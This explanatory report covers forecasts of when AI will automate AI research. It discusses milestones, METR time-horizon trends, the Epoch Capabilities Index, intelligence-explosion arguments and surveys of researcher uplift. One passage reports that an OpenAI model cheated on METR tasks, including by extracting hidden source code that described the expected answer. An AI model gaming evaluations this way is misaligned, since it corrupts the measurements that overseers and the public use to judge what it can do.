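# Forecasting when AI will match human AI researchers, and whether progress could jump

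## What exactly is being forecast

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of developing AI, from writing code to choosing which ideas to test. Forecasters estimate when AI systems will do that work as well as human researchers, and whether AI progress would then speed up sharply or jump ahead of its trend. Mathematicians began speculating about this in the 1950s and 1960s, and AI companies already use their own models to help build the next ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

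Published dates range from the next few years to the next century, partly because forecasters disagree about the evidence and partly because they are forecasting different events. The choice of event can matter more than anything else. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. It is hard to see why full automation should take 69 years longer.

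### The work and its inputs

Toner and colleagues wrote up a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. They divide AI research into two jobs, which overlap in practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs, and build the datasets and simulated environments in which models train.

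Suppose a scientist suspects that a different mix of training data would make models better at mathematics. An engineer writes code to assemble the mix. The team trains a few small models on it and compares them with models trained on the old mix. If the gain persists as the models get larger, the team uses the new mix in the company's next big training run, which can last three months or more. Most such ideas fail at one of these steps.

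People disagree about how much originality this takes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* that it usually takes little, because most progress comes from scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks, fixing it and scaling again. He says ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart. If Clark is right, AI systems could advance the field without ever having such an idea, though more slowly than if they had them.

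An AI company divides its computing power, or compute, between training its main models (training compute) and testing ideas (experiment compute). Both draw on the same stock of chips, so the company can never test everything its staff think of. Research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, is therefore valuable. A researcher whose picks succeed twice as often gets roughly twice as much from the same chips.

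Forecasters also usually combine progress from more chips and better methods into one measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, uses it in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa assumes that training compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029, and that software efficiency was growing by a factor of about 5 a year in January 2026. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by about 13 a year. At that rate, a training run a year from now would achieve as much as a run with 13 times today's compute and today's methods.

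Effective compute is hard to measure. A method is five times more efficient if it reaches the same capability with a fifth of the compute, but whether the capability is the same depends on the test used. In a summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged this problem and added that it has become doubtful that one figure for training compute can determine what a model can do. By default, its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one score. In the project's model, every tenfold rise in effective compute still adds the same number of ECI points.

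### The feedback loop

Turing (1951) suggested in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they could think. The statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it its own construction and then asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

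Good reached his conclusion too quickly. A machine that outperforms its designers can improve on their work, but the next improvement may take more effort than the last one saved. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on which amount of effort is larger, and Good gave no way to compare them.

In a modern version of the argument, AI systems that are good at AI research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which add to it again. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on feedback through better software, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better chips need years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that a leading company, which employs thousands of researchers, could run the equivalent of at least millions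 of top researchers on its present compute if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as current ones.

Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, so this kind of feedback is not new. Chan and colleagues think AI would differ by taking over more of the work, so that each software advance speeds up a larger share of the process. They weigh this against diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps such as long training runs that take time however many workers there are.

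### Timeline and takeoff

The question of when AI will match human researchers is separate from the question of how fast AI will progress afterward. Forecasters call the answer to the first a timeline and the answer to the second a takeoff.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the timeline ends when AI can do all of a company's coding. Takeoff is the period from then until artificial superintelligence (ASI), and it includes the automation of research taste. The project defines ASI as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. A narrower milestone applies the same rule to AI research alone. If a company's best researcher is three standard deviations above its median researcher, an AI would have to be nine above the median. In some of the project's simulations, AI goes from full research automation to ASI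 in months. In others, the acceleration fades and further progress requires more chips.

Timeline forecasts have better evidence than takeoff forecasts because they can draw on trends that people have already measured, whereas takeoff concerns conditions nobody has seen. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, has limited trust in its model's timeline forecasts and even less in its takeoff forecasts.

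The questions interact. AI that does part of the research already speeds up progress toward full automation, so some of the feedback loop occurs before that milestone. In the project's simulations, early arrival also tends to go with fast takeoff, because the same assumptions produce both. Kokotajlo has doubts about that link because if the milestone comes late, companies will have far more compute by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

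### Five milestones

Forecasters have proposed at least five kinds of event to put a date on.

| Milestone | What counts as arrival | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | The company's own managers and engineers |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI can do all of a company's AI research, coding included, with research taste to match the company's best human researcher | The company's research leads |
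| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work | Outside testers and employers, once they have access |
| 99% of AI research automated | People still do only 1% of the tasks that make up AI research | Staff with detailed records of who does what |
| A model trains its successor | A leading model produces the next one with no human involvement | The company; outsiders can try it with small models |

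**AC** has the plainest wording of the milestones, taken from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The project uses a stricter test for its calculations. AC has arrived if a present-day company with no human coders, and with the AI running on 5% of its compute, would work as fast as it would with human coders who had no AI. The test compares AI alone with people alone, so a company could pass it even if people working *with* AI were still faster than either.

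No company is likely to face that choice, and a reader commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked how anyone would know when the moment had come. The reader also wondered whether development might speed up tenfold or a hundredfold before companies could lay off their engineers. The project has since moved partway toward this view. It now gives most weight to a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up coders, and Kokotajlo guesses that AC corresponds to a speed-up of about 20x.

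**SAR** requires research taste in addition to everything AC requires. Using 1% of the company's compute, the AI must choose and interpret experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of copies of the company's top researcher would. Taste is hard to observe because it may take months to see that an experiment was a good choice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a partial test. The company found moments in real research sessions where a researcher had made a bad choice, showed its models only the work up to that point, and had another model judge whether the AI or the person proposed the better next step. Because the person had chosen badly in every case, the test can compare models with each other but cannot show that any of them matches a good researcher.

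**TED-AI** is what the AI Futures Project means when it uses the looser term AGI (artificial general intelligence). Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the system must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once, rather than all of them, using half of the country's AI-relevant compute. Of the five events, the public would be most likely to notice this one, but only after a company had released the system and employers had taught it how their businesses work.

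**A percentage** looks more exact than a hypothetical choice. Kwa's model for METR shows where the difficulty lies. Let *f* be the share of research tasks that AI can do. If people work only on the rest, and the automated tasks never hold them up, the human labor available for each remaining task grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f*)

The factor is 2 at 50% automation, 10 at 90%, 100 at 99% and 200 at 99.5%. Near 99%, an error of half a percentage point therefore doubles the result, and an error that size is far too small to detect in a company's records. A hundred times the labor also doesn't mean a hundred times the progress, since experiments still need compute. In the model, each gain in capability automates a constant fraction of the work people still do, so automation never reaches 100%, which is why Kwa chose 99%.

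**A model that trains its successor** is the milestone closest to Good's original idea and the easiest to demonstrate. Clark, who put the chance at about 60% by the end of 2028, expects a demonstration with a small model before one with a leading model, which costs far more and takes the effort of many people. A forecaster using this milestone has to say which of those counts, whether the successor must be better than the model that trained it, and whether the AI must have found the improvements itself. The last condition matters because a model that reruns its maker's existing recipe shows engineering skill but not research taste.

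### Why capability, adoption and speed-up come apart

A milestone can be about what AI is able to do, what companies use it for, or how much that use speeds up progress. Forecasters often confuse these, though they could happen years apart.

AI adoption can grow faster than the productivity gains it brings. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an analysis from the autumn of 2025, judged that this had not come true, but it objected more to using the share of code written by AI as a measure. By then, Anthropic's models were probably writing most of the code the company kept, but its employees estimated their own speed-up at only 20 to 40%.

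Speeding up one job in AI research can also speed up overall progress by much less. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimated that making engineers ten times faster might make AI progress only about 70% faster, because the engineers would finish their code sooner and then wait for experiments to run. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as its models write it.

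Outsiders see the results later still. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and current reporting rules either omit this internal use or don't specify what companies must report, according to Chan and colleagues. Participants in the Georgetown workshop thought AI research could accelerate enormously inside a company, with few visible effects until its systems began to act in the world. A forecast of AC or SAR could therefore come true months before anyone outside the company could confirm it.

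### Making a vague prediction testable

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The phrase came from an essay by Amodei, who described systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Redwood Research tried to turn this description into a prediction that could be proved wrong.

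According to the analysis, a system that fits Amodei's description should be able to do three things: carry AI research forward without human help at least about as fast as people do; take over nearly all the remote research work of most companies or laboratories in most relevant fields, one organization at a time; and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. "Early 2027" most naturally means the first third of the year, though a generous reader might allow the first half. The prediction has therefore clearly failed if AI systems plainly cannot do these things at the start of July 2027. AI research is the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people inside AI companies.

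The probability was harder to determine because Anthropic's wording varied. Anthropic wrote "we expect" in its blog post, which suggests better than even odds, but "could emerge as soon as" in its formal submission. Amodei wrote in his essay that it "could come as early as 2026", but warned that it might take much longer. Redwood Research settled on 50% as a fair reading of Anthropic's position, though the Redwood author's own estimate was 6%.

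These two probabilities determine how much the outcome should change an observer's mind. If powerful AI fails to arrive, an observer who started out undecided between the two views should move to about 65% confidence in the sceptical one. That is a modest shift, because a miss had a 94% chance under the sceptical view and a 50% chance under Anthropic's. If powerful AI does arrive, the same observer should move to about 89% confidence in Anthropic's view.

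Intermediate checks provide more evidence, and sooner. Anthropic had published hardly any, so the author built some by working backward from March 2027. The author started with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, and shortened its timetable to 60% of its original length.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Work that AI completes more often than not |
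|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Tasks that take an engineer about an hour and a half |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks of a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Virtually all AI research |

A speed-up of 3 here means that AI helps the company as much as if its research engineers did all their work, including meetings, three times faster. The author expected a much slower year, with December 2026 looking like the table's March, but said in advance that the 6% would rise to about 15% if June's row came true.

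Events so far have counted against both sides. By June 2026, Anthropic reported that METR had measured the length of task one of its models completes half the time at 16 hours or more, a level that Redwood Research's trend line had put at the end of the year. But the table's forecasts require faster progress than *AI 2027*, and in the summer the AI Futures Project judged that actual progress was running at 70 to 90% of that scenario's speed. In August, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision. That is far short of the table's row for December, even though the figure covers more than engineering, but the July 2027 deadline has not yet passed.

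### Reading a forecast distribution

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates for a 10% and a 90% chance.

These distributions usually have a long tail of late dates. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave AC a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. Lifland has since revised the dates, but the much longer gap after the median is typical. Arrival cannot come earlier than today, but a missing idea or a slowdown in chip production could delay it for decades.

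For this reason the most likely single year, called the mode, can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 12% chance of arriving in 2027, 18% in 2028, 13% in 2029, 9% in 2030 and 7% in 2031, with the remaining 41% spread thinly over later years or on "never". The mode is 2028, but the median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%. The forecaster sees a 70% chance that the event will come after 2028 or never happen.

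*AI 2027* was set in a year its team considered especially likely, but when it was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When the AI Futures Project released its new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode, the year used in the story, with new medians or with a single run of the model, and so overstated how much later the forecasts had become. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains the figures. It also warns that running a model once, with every input at its median, can give a quite different date from the median of many runs with varied inputs.

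A median also moves later as time passes without the event. If 2027 ends without it in the invented forecast, 88% of the original probability is left, and the halfway point of that remainder falls in 2031. The median is now a year later, although the forecaster has learned only that the event did not come early.

Finally, a forecast date may be conditional. Since the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. A reader who expects such a slowdown would expect later dates than the published ones.

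## Extending trends in task length and test scores

The simplest way to forecast when AI will automate AI research is to plot a measure of AI ability against time, draw a line through the points and see when the line reaches a chosen level. This requires a measure that has risen steadily and a reason to think the chosen level matters, but no theory of how AI research works.

Most such forecasts use the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. Models usually work several times faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

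### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's current procedure. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.

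METR then gives a model the tools it needs and runs it about six times on every task. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter.

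METR's data file, as quoted in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Those figures imply a *β* of about 0.8. The curve then predicts success on 91% of one-hour tasks, 65% of eight-hour tasks and 14% of 167-hour tasks, a length METR treats as a month of work. Tasks that long are far outside the range METR tested.

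These percentages combine failures on tasks a model never completes with failures on tasks it sometimes completes. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again helps only on the tasks with mixed results.

### How fast the horizon has grown

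Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again. The estimated doubling time now depends heavily on the year the trend line starts.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
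| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

In October 2026, the newest fit Metavert found in METR's data gave a doubling time of 129 days for models released since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

Part of the change came from the new tasks. With the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better, but that its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The old suite also showed faster growth after 2024, so the new tasks don't explain all of the speed-up.

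### Turning a horizon into a date

The number of doublings between two horizons is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Multiplying it by the doubling time gives the wait.

METR reported the early Mythos Preview's horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55. This projection starts from 16 hours in March 2026, shortly before the model's release in April. A work-month of 167 hours is 10.4 times as long, or about 3.4 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, which falls between METR's estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024, it would reach a work-month in 12 months, in March 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it would take 24 months, until March 2028. A horizon of 1,000 hours, or six months of work, is about six doublings away. Reaching it would take 21 months at the fast rate, until December 2027, or 42 months at the slow rate, until September 2029.

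The table repeats the calculation for the ends of the interval and for the 80% standard. Each cell lists the wait at the fast rate, then the wait at the slow rate.

| Starting horizon | Months to 167 hours | Months to 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 12 or 24 | 21 or 42 |
| 8.5 hours (low end) | 15 or 30 | 24 or 48 |
| 55 hours (high end) | 6 or 11 | 15 or 29 |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 20 or 40 | 29 or 58 |

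The interval is wide, but if the starting point is off by a factor of two, the date moves by only one doubling time. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date for work-month tasks by 8 or 17 months. For the more distant target, the doubling time matters most.

The starting point may also be too low. Barry, who analyzes time horizons at METR, says the early version seems noticeably less capable than the one Anthropic released in April.

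Kwa and colleagues originally projected that AI would complete tasks requiring a month of work in 2030. Extrapolating at the slow rate now gives a date two years earlier, because models have improved faster than that projection. Chan and colleagues extend the fast trend and expect AI to complete tasks of several months by mid-2028. Their forecast is cautious, because at their doubling time of about three months, 16 hours in March 2026 would become roughly four years of work by then. It therefore leaves room for slower growth or a stricter standard than a 50% success rate.

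### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters can also extrapolate test scores, but a single test rarely stays useful long enough to show a trend. It starts out too hard for any model and soon becomes too easy, or its questions leak into training data. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, which had been a standard coding test, because of such leaks (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

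The ECI gets around this by joining many tests together, 37 of them according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability, *C*, and the test's difficulty, *D*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared if other models have taken both tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150.

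Suppose that a gain of 14 points on the index multiplies a model's odds of success on some test by four. A model that scores 50% on the test would score 80% after gaining 14 index points and 94% after gaining 14 more. The test score rises by 30 percentage points and then by 14, although the two gains are equal on the index. The index can therefore keep rising in a straight line while scores on individual tests level off.

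In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gain as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 takes about 17 months. The post *METR Time Horizons* points out that progress on the index became about twice as fast in early 2024, around the time METR's trend steepened. This is useful support, since the index covers much more than METR's software tasks, although AI companies train hard for both. (Anthropic also keeps its own version of the index, with internal tests.)

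The index has no equivalent of a work-month. Nobody knows how many points a good AI researcher would score, so a forecaster has to tie the scale to something else before reading a date off it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the deeper objection that no known scale of AI capability has equal steps, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. A straight line on the index may therefore reflect the way Epoch AI built the scale as much as the way AI improves. The objection also applies to time horizons, because the step from one hour to two need not be as hard as the step from one month to two.

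### Running out of long tasks

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, five take 16 or more, and none takes over 30. METR has timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest. If the trend has continued since March 2026, December's best models have horizons of about 39 hours at the slow rate or 95 hours at the fast one. Both are longer than the longest task, so METR can't use these tasks to tell which rate is right.

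Because there are so few long tasks, choices that once made little difference to the estimated horizon now change it. METR's analysis of its modeling assumptions uses Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, as its main example. Leaving out publicly available tasks cuts that horizon to about seven hours. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed lowers it to nine hours, even though this improves the model's record. The fitted curve no longer has to account for a few careless failures on easy tasks, so it drops more steeply at the long end. The same change nearly doubles the 80% horizon.

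The task lengths are rough estimates. METR found that 80% of them were within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are also more likely to be overestimates, because an upward error can place a task among the longest. METR's best guess was that correcting for this would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

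Cheating now causes an even larger spread. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, discarding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. At the fast rate, the horizon would reach a work-month in 14 months from the first figure and four months from the second. The third figure already exceeds a work-month.

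METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so this evaluation isn't independent evidence for the trend. As of October, Metavert listed no METR horizon for any newer leading model.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to build and to time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff doubted that colleagues could make enough new software tasks to keep up through the end of 2026. The post also describes AI agents writing a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons would suggest. However, those projects had unusually exact specifications, which most research lacks.

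### From passing a test to doing usable work

METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly described and easy for a program to score. People doing real research draw on earlier conversations, half-documented code and a sense of what their colleagues want. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured one part of the gap between test results and usable work. In SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that OpenAI dropped, a model tries to fix a real problem in an open-source project, and automated tests check the fix. METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 fixes written by five AI models and say whether they would accept each one into the project. The reviewers did not know whether a person or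 an AI had written each fix.

To see how strict the reviewers were, METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these, so METR scaled the AI results up to account for their strictness. Even then, the reviewers would have turned down about half of the AI fixes that passed the automated tests. Some had untidy code or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or did not fix the original problem.

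This doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. They had one attempt, while a human developer would usually get comments and try again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also more than a year old by December 2026.

If such a gap stays the same size, it delays the forecast date by a fixed amount. For example, if real research needs a horizon ten times longer than tidy tasks do, reaching it takes 3.3 more doublings, or 12 months at the fast rate and 23 at the slow one. If usable work also improves more slowly than test scores, the delay keeps growing. METR found some sign of this. The share of fixes that reviewers would accept rose by about 10 percentage points a year less than the share that passed the tests, but the difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR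 kept only models that were the best available at their release.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of work, such as self-driving and computer use. Time horizons grew exponentially there too, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, which puts them about 19 to 23 months behind at the fast rate. This delay may not apply to AI research, because an AI researcher that works mainly through code may never need to operate a computer by sight.

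### Which horizon would match a researcher

A work-month is a convenient target, but nobody has shown that an AI with a 167-hour horizon could replace a researcher. In a note for METR (2026), Kwa considers an AI with a three-year horizon. It might be able to do a three-year project with the feedback a manager normally gives, or to do the whole job alone. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with people, so results on them can't show which is true.

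The required success rate also complicates forecasting. Succeeding on half of attempts may be enough when a person can quickly check the results and discard the failures. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot. Measuring the task length at which an AI succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, more than METR has in total.

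Doubling an AI's time horizon also doesn't necessarily double the amount of work it automates. The AI may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, and each will take a person longer to resolve. A forecast of when AI will reach a 1,000-hour horizon is therefore a forecast of when it will reach a certain score on a certain kind of task. Using that forecast to predict when AI will reach AC or SAR requires a further assumption that can't be derived from the trend.

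### Whether the trend will bend

All the dates so far are based on a constant doubling time. Todd reports a common argument that doublings should get quicker, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. Kwa is persuaded by a related argument that the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI as capable as people could do tasks of any length.

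A reader of Todd's article replied that people don't develop this way. Being able to add a large feature alone in a few weeks doesn't make a junior programmer ready to plan and lead a million-line project. If longer projects also require new skills, each doubling could stay as hard as the last.

The doublings could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the growth since 2024 to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which models practice tasks and learn from whether they succeed. Companies could expand it quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power. The post predicted that growth would start slowing in 2026 or 2027 and then return to doubling every seven months. By its estimate, two years of fast growth would still have left horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied.

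Small, steady changes in the doubling time have a large effect on the forecast. If the first doubling takes 3.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows from 16 hours to 1,000 in about 16 months, compared with 21 months if the doubling time stays constant. Infinitely many of these shrinking doublings would take only 35 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite in early 2029. If each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, reaching 1,000 hours would take 27 months, and the horizon would never become infinite.

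We can't tell from past data which of these is closer to the truth. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable curves to METR's results and found that all four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. According to Kwa, changing only the AI Futures Project model's setting for how difficulty changes from one doubling to the next can move the arrival of AC from 2028 to 2050.

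## Measuring how much AI helps researchers now

Forecasters express how much AI helps researchers as labor uplift, which test scores don't measure. It is the factor by which a company's human researchers would have to speed up, without AI, to get as much done as the company does with AI. Doubling the number of researchers would help less than an uplift of 2, because the extra people would have to coordinate and would sometimes duplicate each other's work.

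Nobody can directly observe uplift, or how much AI helps researchers, because no company runs a copy of itself without AI for comparison. People instead infer it from company records, ask staff to estimate it, or run experiments in which developers do some of their work without AI. The automated share, or the part of the work that AI does, is easier to measure.

### What company records contain

Anthropic's model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company approved in January 2025, and over 80% by May 2026. The 80% figure counts only lines that enter Anthropic's main codebase, while its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also cover scripts and experimental code. In both counts, a line counts as Claude's even if an engineer specified it closely and then spent an hour checking it.

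Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* extends the count from code to all of the company's AI research and development. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated them on Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale of automation. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. By August, 26% of the work had reached that level, and none had reached level 5, where AI needs no human.

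Chan and colleagues put the starting point at 1% in March 2026, while IT之家 puts it at under 1% in February. Either way, nearly all the growth happened within about half a year. The same family of models did the work and graded it, so the figure is too high if Claude overrates its own role.

If the 26% of tasks that Claude led once took 26% of people's time and now take none, people have 1.35 times as much time for everything else. The true uplift could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and people and AI at least collaborated on over 90% of the total. It could also be smaller, because supervision takes time and some of the July tasks may be ones nobody would have done before.

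OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organization ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. The median researcher, ranked by use, consumed more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agent-workdays measure effort, including repeated work, dead ends and work that people discard, so an agent-workday is not equivalent to a day of a researcher's output.

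Other OpenAI records come closer to measuring results. In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's supply of chips had also grown a great deal. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal help channels, and one team stopped holding its troubleshooting office hours. Agents succeeded more often on tasks of every length, but people still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents produced.

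OpenAI concluded that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate take up more of people's effort as the other tasks require less.

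Outsiders can check little of this. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence in the autumn, but the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

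### Asking the staff

A survey is the easiest way to estimate uplift, and companies have based safety decisions on very small ones. In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so the judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR noted in its review. They estimated their own productivity gains at 30% to 700% (a factor of 1.3 to 8), with a median of 100% (a factor of 2) and a mean of 152%.

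METR found that the survey provided little evidence about risk. It criticized the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters when each person is 6% of the sample. Its argument focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before then. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests.

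Anthropic's next poll, in March 2026, was larger. It asked 130 people from its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. The median answer was about 4x as much output with the model. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

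The wording can be read in two ways. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes may estimate that it would have taken a day by hand and count the whole day as a gain, even though they would have skipped the chart without AI. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys count gains this way, so it distinguishes speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) from value (how much more useful work a person gets done).

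Suppose that in a 40-hour week a researcher using AI finishes work that would have taken 120 hours without it. Half of those 120 hours are core research, and the other half are work on charts and tools, which is worth a quarter as much per hour. The speed gain is 120 / 40, or 3x. The value gain is (60 + 15) / 40, or about 1.9x.

METR's own survey, run from February to April 2026, showed a similar gap. It covered 349 technical workers, among them 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. Respondents reported a median speed gain of 3x, while their median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. They put their value gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

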